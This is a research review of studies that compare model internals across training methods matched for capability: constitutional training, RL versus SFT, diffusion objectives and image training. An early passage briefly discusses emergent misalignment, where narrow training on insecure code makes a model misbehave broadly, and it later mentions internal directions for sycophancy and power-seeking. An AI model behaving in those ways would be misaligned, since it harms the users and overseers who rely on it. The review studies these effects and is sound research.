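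In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released models that would suit an internal comparison. They trained three open models on 11 constitutions, each describing a character such as "loving" or "sarcastic". A teacher model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred answers, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones without the constitution. They trained each model on these pairs with DPO, then on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations with itself.

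In Maiya and colleagues' study, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits they might adopt had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. Benchmark scores barely changed for the well-meaning characters tested, so the models before and after that training make reasonable matched-capability pairs. But the study evaluates only behaviour and benchmark scores, and it includes no models trained on a neutral constitution or on human preferences.

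*Context Awareness* uses these models to test whether constitutional training protects against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more broadly. The baseline had no character training and therefore less fine-tuning, which could matter because OpenAI found that a little further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment, even with data unrelated to the original problem. The claim that the principles themselves protect the model is untested.

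### The missing experiment

To test the strong claim, researchers could start with one base model and train copies of it in four ways, using equal amounts of data and compute:

- **Constitution:** the model trains on answers that an AI wrote or chose according to written principles.
- **Neutral text:** the pipeline is the same, but the principles have no moral content, such as "I read the whole message before I reply".
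- **Human preference labels:** people choose between the same pairs of answers, without seeing the constitution.
- **Unrelated fine-tuning:** the model trains on something like translation for the same number of steps.

Some invented feature scores show why all four are necessary:

| Training | Feature score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20 |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | 23 |
| Neutral text | 31 |
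| Human preference labels | 33 |
| Constitution | 34 |

Comparing only the constitutional model with the base model would show an increase of 14 points. Of those, 3 come with any fine-tuning, 8 come from the pipeline, and only 3 come from the content of the principles. The strong claim depends on the comparison with human labels, where the difference is 1 point. A difference that small could easily be chance, so each kind of training would need several runs with different seeds.

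The researchers should run all the models on the same texts in the same chat format, and train new probes for each model as well as reusing the old ones. They would also have to check capability and behaviour after training, because equal amounts of data may not change the models equally. Neutral principles would probably give the model much less to learn, because the preferred and rejected answers would be so similar.

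Nobody has published a version of this experiment that compares the models' internals, so it remains untested whether constitutional training produces features that ordinary preference training would not. Parts of the experiment are possible with public models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each. For three of them, some documents contained short first-person reflections based on a constitution. All five then had the same post-training. The versions trained on reflections from the start of pretraining put truthfulness and justice first among their values, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

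The team released these models and their pretraining checkpoints. Hugging Face also hosts models from the study *Constitutional Midtraining*, including a control trained only on replayed data. With either set, researchers could test whether adding constitutional text changes a model's internals. They would still need a version trained on human preference labels to test whether ordinary preference training makes the same changes.

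## Do training methods matched for performance still produce different internals?

Several groups have trained copies of one model with either reinforcement learning or SFT and compared copies that perform equally well. This kind of comparison is missing for constitutional training. It avoids estimating the effect of capability by regression, but the reliability of the result depends on how closely the copies' performance is matched.

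### How to make a matched pair

One way to match two models' performance is to save checkpoints throughout both training runs and pick one from each with the same loss. Losses are comparable only if both runs have the same objective, so this method can't match a model that learns to predict the next word with one that learns from rewards. Even at equal loss, the models may be good at different things, and one may have needed far more data to reach that loss.

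Researchers can match any two training methods on a task score, but one of the models may have lost abilities that the task doesn't test. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* that two models with the same benchmark score may also give very different answers.

Researchers can also use distillation, which trains one model to imitate the other's answers. This matches behaviour more closely, at least on the training prompts. If the two models started from different base models, differences in pretraining remain. Distillation also tests a narrower claim, that a training method changes a model's internals in ways that training another model on its answers doesn't reproduce.

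Matching the training itself is difficult. Rajani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, keeping the batch sizes, number of questions and random seed the same. SFT changed the weights and the model's predictions much more, but it needed a learning rate about 50 times higher than GRPO's to work at all. The benchmark scores also differed, so this comparison can't show whether SFT changes the weights more for the same improvement.

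### Equal scores, unequal forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. For mathematics and science, SFT learned from correct answers written by stronger models. Reinforcement learning used only a reward for correct answers.

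Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured each one on the new task and on six older benchmarks. They then compared the best trade-offs between new and old performance that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could reach. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had hardly changed the old scores, while SFT had lowered them substantially.

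Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL divergence = average over prompts of the sum over answers of [starting probability × log(starting probability ÷ trained probability)]

It is 0 if training changes nothing, and it grows quickly when an answer that used to be common becomes rare. In this invented example, a question has two acceptable answers:

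| | Starting model | Trained model 1 | Trained model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct answer A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Probability of correct answer B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Probability of a wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.43 | 2.20 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved about five times as far. Reinforcement learning tends to produce a model like the first, because it samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely, which roughly preserves the correct answers' relative probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves the model towards whatever answers the examples contain, including ones it would rarely have given.

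In the language models, a curve based on KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. To test this further, Shenfeld and colleagues used an image network small enough to train about 500 times per method. They first trained it to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. They then trained it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in weights explained at most 58% and the change in activations at most 55%.

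The researchers could also calculate the ideal SFT labels for this network, which give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, they ran SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the student matched its teacher on both tasks to within noise. So in this network, how well old abilities survived depended on which answers the network learned to give, not on the training algorithm itself.

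Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the internals of SFT and reinforcement-learning models with similar accuracy on the new task. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and measured each one's similarity to the starting model with a nearest-neighbour version of CKA. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

The claim that the two methods leave different internals at equal task accuracy held up. However, the SFT models had forgotten more, so they were probably less capable overall, which could explain some of the difference. A better test would compare a language model trained by reinforcement learning with a student distilled from it, both starting from the same weights. Without that comparison, it is untested whether reinforcement learning changes a model's internals in ways that training on the resulting model's answers does not.

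Shenfeld and colleagues found that a low-precision number format explains why earlier work saw reinforcement learning change only a small part of the weights, while SFT changed nearly all of them. The format rounds very small updates to zero. In a more precise format, reinforcement learning produced equally good models and its updates were no longer sparse.

### Does distance from the starting model explain forgetting?

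*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of the closest matches in performance was for Qwen2.5-7B trained on MMLU. SFT raised its MMLU accuracy by 9.4 points and GRPO by 8.4, but average accuracy on other tasks fell by 14.6 points with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO.

They credit on-policy data, answers the model generates as it trains. Removing GRPO's penalty on divergence made little difference in most cases. SFT on the model's own correct answers, generated once before training, still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run gave slightly smaller gains than GRPO and slightly more forgetting. This result roughly extends the distillation result from the small image network to language models.

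The two groups agree that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but disagree about why. Shenfeld and colleagues say it works by keeping the KL divergence small. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, with some clear exceptions. For example, when Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on MMLU using its own initial answers, its divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it trained on a larger model's answers, its divergence was 9.2, but it lost only 11.9 points.

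The correlation of 0.52 probably understates the support for the KL explanation because it pools three tasks with very different scales of divergence. Divergence reached 1,255 on an arithmetic puzzle but never exceeded 50 on MMLU. Calculated from the published figures, the correlations within each task are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90. But these mostly reflect the large gap between GRPO and both kinds of SFT, and divergence predicts poorly which kind of SFT forgets more.

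*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Each comparison had only six data points.

The claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT at equal new-task performance has held up. KL divergence explains much of the difference in forgetting between on-policy and other training, but not much beyond that, so the claim that it determines forgetting whatever the training method was too broad.

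### Which attention heads stay in use?

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the effects of reinforcement learning and SFT on a model's circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then searched for the attention heads whose activations they had to replace to change its answers to chemistry questions. Before training, 297 of the model's 576 heads were in this circuit. After two passes through the training data, 72.5% of those 297 heads were still in the circuit of the reinforcement-learning model, compared with 59.0% for the SFT model.

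The reinforcement-learning model also forgot less, even though its KL divergence was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim in *RL's Razor* is about divergence on the new one, so the finding does not directly contradict that claim.

A bigger problem with the design is that the reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If the result is right, reinforcement learning restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that reinforcement learning after SFT left a model's internal geometry largely as it was after SFT.

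Some of the overlap is also due to chance. In the study's overall comparison, the SFT circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the starting circuit, while the reinforcement-learning circuit had about 296 and included 68%. Random sets of those sizes would include about 46% and 51%. About a third of the 16-point gap therefore comes from the difference in circuit size, and the SFT circuit overlaps with the starting circuit only slightly more than a random set would. Repeating the search on one unchanged model would show how much of the mismatch comes from the search itself. The claim that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than SFT is untested, because no model in the study received reinforcement learning without SFT.

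Other measurements show a similar pattern. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that SFT made the internal directions for concepts such as sycophancy and power-seeking less distinct, while reinforcement learning preserved them. SFT with a KL-divergence penalty fell in between, which suggests that keeping a model's answers close to the starting model's also preserves some of its internals.

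### Reasoning models and their base models

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer. Some learn this by reinforcement learning, others by distillation from a stronger reasoning model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether either method gives a model reasoning behaviours that its base model lacks. They tried to rebuild each reasoning model from its base model:

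1. Use a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking an intermediate result.
2. For each category, train a direction that, when added to the base model's activations, makes it more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.
3. Let the base model write an answer. Wherever the two models disagree about the next token, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, then add that category's direction to the base model's activations.

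The score for this hybrid is the share of the performance gap that it closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. The four hybrids based on reinforcement-learning models recovered 76% of the gap on average. The paper reports an average of 11% for SFT, which matches its detailed results only if it includes QwQ-32B, a model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. The four purely distilled models averaged 8%.

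Most of these pairs differ in size, base model or final score, but three of the reasoning models make a good match. All three started from Qwen2.5-32B, and they score within three points of one another on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
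| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across all three problem sets, the averages were 68% for reinforcement learning and 20% for each of the others. The claim that reinforcement learning and distillation change a base model in different ways still held, though the gap between them was smaller than in the full set. The models are much less closely matched at 1.5 billion parameters, because the distilled model started from a math-specialized version of Qwen and scored 16 points higher on grade-school problems.

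Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has. If so, most features that seem new after reinforcement learning should also exist in the base model. This fits the crosscoder result for a small Qwen model, where nearly all the features attributed to reinforcement learning were wrongly attributed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives similar evidence, since adding a set of features to a base model's activations recovered about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

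The hybrid still relies heavily on the reasoning model. It uses that model at every token, and the directions come from training on that model's answers. But the choice of directions also matters. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random ones of the same length in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the hybrids did worse than the base models. Steering with a random category recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap.

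The other half of the conclusion, that distillation installs new reasoning mechanisms, is untested. As Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, a low score may only mean that a dozen or so directions can't reproduce the change. The distilled models also learned from DeepSeek-R1, whose style of reasoning may be very different from Qwen's. Distilling the reinforcement-learning model into a new copy of Qwen2.5-32B would help separate these explanations. If the hybrid then recovered most of the gap, the teacher's answers would be the important factor, as they were in Shenfeld and colleagues' image network.

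### Next-token and diffusion training

Reinforcement learning and SFT both start from a network that already works, so they may have limited room to reorganize it. Pretraining objectives could affect a model's internals more. For example, a diffusion language model learns to restore a whole text in which some tokens are missing or scrambled, rather than to predict the next token. It writes by refining all positions over several steps.

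*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 was trained by next-token prediction and LLaDA by diffusion from the start. Dream began as Qwen2.5 and was then trained by diffusion. For each model, the paper measures the cosine similarity between a token's activations in one layer and the next. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers, so those layers changed the direction of the activations very little. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream had such a plateau, and Dream's pattern closely followed Qwen2.5's.

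If those early layers do little work, LLaDA should be able to manage without some of them. Goel and colleagues skipped the layers that changed the activations least, never two in a row, and tested the models on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. These are averages of their results:

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Share kept after skipping four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | Diffusion | 56.5% | 93% |
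| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Next token | 58.5% | 43% |
| Dream Instruct | Next token, then diffusion | 66.3% | 29% |
| Dream base | Next token, then diffusion | 54.5% | 65% |

LLaDA and Qwen are close in average accuracy, so capability is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But they also differ in developer, training data and number of layers. Goel and colleagues say that LLaDA was the only diffusion model of this size trained from scratch that they could use, and that a fully controlled comparison has yet to be done. Their claim that the diffusion objective causes the redundancy in early layers is untested.

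Dream is a better-controlled case because it inherited Qwen's weights. The claim that diffusion training reshapes a model's internals did not hold here, at least for a model that had already learned to predict the next token. Dream's instruction-tuned version tolerated skipping four layers less well than Qwen on all four benchmarks. This contradicts Goel and colleagues' suggestion that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipped layers, which they based on comparing Dream's base version with Qwen's instruction-tuned one.

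### Learning to predict a language or to judge it

Researchers can train small models from scratch with different objectives and repeat each run. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, using two-layer networks and an artificial language of 13 words. One network learned to predict the next token. Another, with the same architecture, learned from corrections to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Both became good at their tasks. The first network generated sentences that were new and grammatical 91% of the time, and the second reached 100% accuracy.

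Yang and colleagues then measured how similarly the networks represented the relationships between sentences. The correlation between networks trained on the two objectives was about 0.08 in both layers. Across ten runs of the same objective with different seeds, it averaged 0.71 for prediction and 0.76 to 0.78 for judgment. The difference is far too large to be explained by random seeds, which supports the claim that the two kinds of training produce different internals.

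The claim that the objective alone produces the difference is untested. The training data may also contribute, since the prediction network saw only grammatical sentences while the judgment network also saw ungrammatical ones. The networks also had different tasks, so their scores can't show that they were equally capable.

A third network had the same task as the judgment network but learned from rewards, using a basic form of reinforcement learning. It averaged 96% accuracy at its best, which made it a much closer match to the judgment network in accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared both networks with brain scans of people learning the language. Averaged over ten runs, the judgment network's first layer had a statistically significant match with the scans, but neither layer of the reward network did. This doesn't establish that the two networks differ, because even a small gap can separate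 a significant result from a nonsignificant one. The judgment network's matches also appeared in quite different parts of the brain from run to run. It is therefore untested whether corrections and rewards lead to different internals at equal accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also compared the prediction and judgment networks with people's answers at four checkpoints, chosen so that both networks had made similar progress towards their best performance. At the first two checkpoints, the prediction network's internals matched the pattern of people's answers better in both layers. At the last checkpoint, the judgment network's internals matched better in both layers. Matching the networks only at the end of training would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from matching them only near the start.

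## Does training on images change how a model represents concepts?

Reinforcement learning and SFT can start from the same prompts, but a model that learns from images is always trained on data that a text-only model doesn't get. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to hold the amount of text, the total data or the computing power fixed. Computer vision researchers claim that captions give image models better representations, while researchers in language and cognition claim that images give language models more human-like concepts. The claim about captions has much better evidence behind it.

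### Contrastive training with and without captions

The best-known vision model trained with captions is OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021. It uses contrastive training, in which a network learns to pick an image's partner out of a batch of candidates. One network turns each image into a vector, another turns each caption into a vector, and training makes true pairs more similar than false ones:

loss = −log [exp(similarity to partner ÷ τ) ÷ sum over candidates of exp(similarity ÷ τ)]

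The constant τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.1 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own caption and 0.7 and 0.6 to two other captions. Its own caption then gets 84% of the total, and the loss is 0.17. If all three similarities were equal, its own caption would get a third of the total, and the loss would be 1.10.

SimCLR, an image-only method, uses nearly the same loss as CLIP but pairs each image with an altered copy of itself, for example one that is cropped, flipped or blurred, so it learns to ignore those alterations. CLIP pairs images with captions and learns to ignore whatever the captions leave out.

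OpenAI's CLIP did much better than earlier image-only models, but it also differed from them in its data and many design choices. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues removed most of these differences in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022). They trained CLIP and an image-only method on the same images, with the same type of image network and the same image alterations, and tuned the settings of each extensively. A few differences remained. For instance, CLIP needs a separate network for text and compares each pair with half as many wrong candidates.

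They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its activations to do about a dozen other image-recognition tasks. These are the results for COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs with five carefully written captions each:

| Training | Accuracy on COCO | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 90.6% | 47.2% |
| SimCLR | 89.0% | 56.0% |
| CLIP, one fixed caption per image | 88.4% | 57.5% |
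| CLIP, sampling from five captions | 89.8% | 61.3% |

The result depended on altering the images in the same way for both methods. CLIP normally only resizes and crops its images, and training it that way lowered its accuracy on the other tasks by 10%, enough to put it below SimCLR. Comparing the methods with their usual alterations would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

Captions didn't always help. With fewer than about 50,000 images from COCO, 200,000 from a filtered web collection or 500,000 from the photo site Flickr, CLIP did worse than SimCLR. Above those sizes it did better, and giving SimCLR extra images didn't close the gap. The thresholds differ because COCO captions describe what is in the picture, while Flickr titles often add something the picture doesn't show. One COCO image-caption pair was about as useful as five from Flickr.

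Comparing datasets can't prove that the captions are responsible, since the images differ too. Santurkar and colleagues therefore kept 100,000 web or Flickr images and replaced their captions with descriptions from a captioning model. CLIP trained on these no longer did worse than CLIP trained on COCO. The researchers also wrote artificial captions for COCO from its object labels. Training on captions that named every object, always with the same word, gave 59.2% accuracy on the other tasks, compared with 56.6% for captions that left out objects and varied the words.

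The study supports the claim that captions improve a vision model's representations, provided there are enough images and the captions describe them. It measures the quality of a representation by how well it supports new tasks, so there is no separate capability effect to subtract.

### Do captions make vision models more like people?

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, asked whether a model's representations predict how people learn. In one task, 91 people decided which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictured objects, and found out after each choice whether they were right. The correct answer depended on a property they weren't told about, such as how metallic the object was. In the other task, 82 people chose between pairs of images to earn points.

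The researchers trained a linear model on each network's activations for only the images a participant had already seen, then used its estimates to predict the participant's next choice. Of 86 networks, the seven that best predicted people's choices in the dinosaur task were all CLIP models, as were the top six in the points task. But public CLIP models were also trained on the most data, from 400 million to 2 billion images.

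To separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of data and model size, Demircan and colleagues used models that another group had trained on the same set of about 15 million captioned images, with the CLIP loss, the SimCLR loss or both. At every model size, the models trained with CLIP predicted people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR, and the models trained with both did best. The claim that the image-text objective brings models closer to human learning still held with data and size controlled.

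However, the models' accuracy at the tasks followed the same order. A network that has found the hidden rule will tend to agree with people who have also found it, so CLIP's advantage may come entirely from being better at the task. No one has tested whether captions directly affect human-likeness when accuracy is equal.

The controlled models also contradicted a pattern in the full set. Across the vision models, those whose activations separated object categories more cleanly predicted people better, as did those whose activations were closer to the features behind the hidden rules. But in the controlled comparison, SimCLR scored higher than CLIP on both measures and predicted people less well. The correlations across public models therefore don't explain CLIP's advantage.

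*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, by Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), compares models with people's judgments of which objects are similar. The usual method is to correlate the two sets of similarities, but a model can get a high correlation just by separating animals from vehicles. Takahashi and colleagues instead gave an algorithm the distances between 1,854 objects, for the model and for people, without labeling the objects. The algorithm looked for the matching that best preserved those distances, and a match counted as correct only if it paired an object with itself, such as the model's dog with people's dog.

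The algorithm matched about 20% of the objects correctly with CLIP models, compared with about 0.05% for random matching. With image-only self-supervised models, it matched individual objects no better than chance, but it often matched them to the right broad category.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information matters for precise object representations. They tested the final layer of every network with the same images and matching procedure, but the networks differed in architecture and training data. They used five to eight publicly available networks of each type. Some of the self-supervised networks also came in a version with further training on category labels, which allows a closer comparison, but it tests the effect of labels, not captions. The claim that captions produce the fine-grained match is therefore untested. An obvious next step would be to run the same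 procedure on the models trained on 15 million images.

### Word ratings from language models

For language models, the most prominent evidence comes from ratings of words. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered sensorimotor features, such as how strongly people experience a thing by touch or with their legs, and non-sensorimotor features, such as how pleasant a word is or how easily it calls up a mental picture.

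The study used two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. Summarizing the results in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) write that the models agreed with people most on non-sensorimotor ratings, less on sensory ratings and least on movement ratings. GPT-4 and Gemini matched people's vision-related ratings better than the text-only models did.

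An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives figures for the two OpenAI models. These are correlations with human ratings:

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
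| Experience with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Across 18 ratings, GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on those more closely related to sight (a correlation of 0.77). This was the researchers' main reason for attributing the improvement to training on images. Room for improvement may explain part of the pattern, since GPT-3.5 did very badly on the two most visual ratings and had little left to gain on pleasantness. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 also had plenty of room to improve on excitement, and GPT-4 did no better there.

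Capability is the bigger problem, because it changed along with image training in both pairs. GPT-4 was a much stronger model than GPT-3.5 in general, and Gemini was a later generation than PaLM. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI published too little about GPT-4 for them to isolate the effect of images. GPT-4's agreement on legs and feet also rose by 0.20, which is hard to attribute to image training.

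The question may also favour models with more general knowledge. When the researchers asked the models how strongly they experienced a word, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then asked how strongly *human beings* experience it, which a model can learn a lot about from reading. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a study of ambiguous words, cites a finding that fine-tuning on a sample of human ratings can substantially improve models' sensorimotor ratings, so image training is not the only way to improve them. The claim that image training caused GPT-4's and Gemini's advantage is untested.

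### Two Qwen models and their vision versions

A fairer comparison would use two models of the same size from the same developer. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, include two such pairs among their 21 models, Qwen3 and its vision version Qwen3-VL at 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, emotion, morality and time. These are the average correlations with people's ratings, where the estimated ceiling is about 0.87:

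| Size | Text-only Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.507 | 0.457 |
| 8 billion | 0.703 | 0.517 |

The text-only model did better in both pairs. The larger text-only model's correlation was 0.196 higher than the smaller one's. A difference in capability can therefore produce a large gain in human-likeness without any training on images, which makes the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 look even less conclusive.

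Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to freely list properties of abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion and word association. The vision versions were again less like people overall, by 0.019 at 4 billion parameters and 0.100 at 8 billion. On sensory and motor properties alone, the vision version was slightly more like people at 4 billion (+0.009) and less like them at 8 billion (−0.038). If training on images made a language model's concepts more human-like in general, one would expect at least the sensory properties to improve.

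The two versions in each pair may also differ in their text data, objectives and post-training, so these results don't show that images made the ratings worse. But the general claim that image training makes a language model's concepts more human-like failed in both pairs. The regression on 77 open models also found no positive effect of image training on human-likeness. The narrower claim about visual ratings is still untested, because the published averages combine ratings of colour and shape with ratings on scales like morality.

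All of these studies measure models' answers, but Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to search inside two Gemma 3 models for features that tracked human ratings. For most scales, the best feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, including sensory scales on which the models' explicit ratings were far from the human ones. Picking the best of many candidate features inflates such correlations, but low agreement between a model's ratings and people's doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The analysis has no text-only model for comparison, so it can't show whether the features came from images.

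### Training from scratch with a fixed amount of text

The cleanest way to test the effect of images is to control all of training. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those used for each token). Every model got 250 billion tokens of text, and some also got up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and web documents that mix text with pictures.

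At every size, the models trained with and without images had about the same average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks, so they make good matched-capability pairs, at least by this measure. But the models trained with images did better on two text-only tests of spatial reasoning, which used mazes and maps described in words. Their advantage was marginal at 71 and 128 million parameters and grew substantially with size, up to 3 billion.

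The amount of text, model size and average text ability were all equal, so none of them can explain the difference. The claim that image training improves text-only spatial reasoning therefore held up, but it is a claim about behaviour. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models store spatial structure learned from images in parameters they also use for text, but they didn't examine the models' internals to test this.

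The image-trained models also got up to 30% more tokens and more compute. General benefits from extra training should have raised the average text scores too, so this probably isn't the main reason. A more serious worry is that the extra documents also contain text, such as captions, which often describe where things are. A model could learn spatial language from that text without using the images. Training a third set of models on the same documents with the pictures removed would separate the effect of the images from the effect of the text.

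### Removing a visual direction from text-only reasoning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, did examine internals. They asked whether models trained on images use something visual even when a problem contains only text. For most models, they found a visual direction *v* by subtracting the average activation on images from the average on text, and scaled it to length 1. They then gave the model a text-only problem and removed this direction as it worked:

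new activation = activation − (activation · *v*) × *v*

To allow for general damage, they compared spatial tasks with control tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions:

selective damage = change on control task − change on spatial task

For Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles images and text as one stream of tokens, Zhang and colleagues took the direction from the token embeddings instead. Removing it lowered accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. The selective damage, which is the difference between these two changes, was 33.2 points, and none of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The researchers found some kind of selective damage in all ten models they tested, although one needed a direction computed differently.

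This shows that the models use the direction, but not that image training put it there. To test that, Zhang and colleagues removed the same directions from text-only models:

| Source of the direction | Text-only model | Result in the text-only model | Result in the image-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | LLaMA-7B | 2.0-point drop in following directions | 27.2-point drop |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 points of selective damage | Not reported |
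| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | About 34 points of selective damage | 30.0 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that image training introduced the direction in Chameleon and strengthened an existing one in Qwen. The conclusion about Chameleon depends on treating LLaMA-7B as Chameleon without image training. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, so the two models share no starting weights, and a direction in one needn't mean anything in the other. Zhang and colleagues warn that moving a direction between unrelated model families usually has no effect and that we learn little from it. Whether image training introduced the direction in Chameleon is therefore untested.

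The control is much more informative in the Qwen models, and it contradicts the claim that image training created the direction. Qwen2.5-7B, whose developer documents its pretraining as text only, already relied on the direction. The claim that images strengthened it is also doubtful, since the selective damage was no larger in Qwen3-VL-8B than in the text-only model. The damage in Qwen3-VL-8B was more specific, though, because removing the direction from the text-only model also lowered scores on every task by about 5 points. Computing the direction from real photographs instead of random pixels raised the damage in Qwen3-VL-8B from 30.0 to 79.3 points, but the comparison with the text-only model uses the weaker, random-pixel direction.

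### The capability floor

If a model can't do a task, an intervention can't make it worse at that task, so the intervention may appear to have no effect. Zhang and colleagues tested models on mental rotation, paper folding and seeing a scene from another viewpoint, all described in words. Each question had four options, so guessing gives 25%. They therefore drew no conclusions where a model scored below 35% before the intervention, apart from one borderline result that they flagged. Chameleon-7B scored at or below chance on every test, so the evidence comes from Qwen3-VL.

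The clearest result is on taking another viewpoint, where Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easier version and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the harder one, though it still gave complete answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's drop from 78% to 23% on mental rotation is less clear, because the share of questions with a usable answer also fell, from 77% to 40%.

A similar floor would have excluded the Chameleon result that Zhang and colleagues emphasize most. Following directions is a yes-or-no task, so guessing gives 50%, but Chameleon scored between 37% and 47% before the intervention in the runs with a published starting score. They acknowledge that changes on such tasks partly reflect a shift in which answers the model gives. The 33.2-point figure is therefore weak evidence about spatial reasoning.

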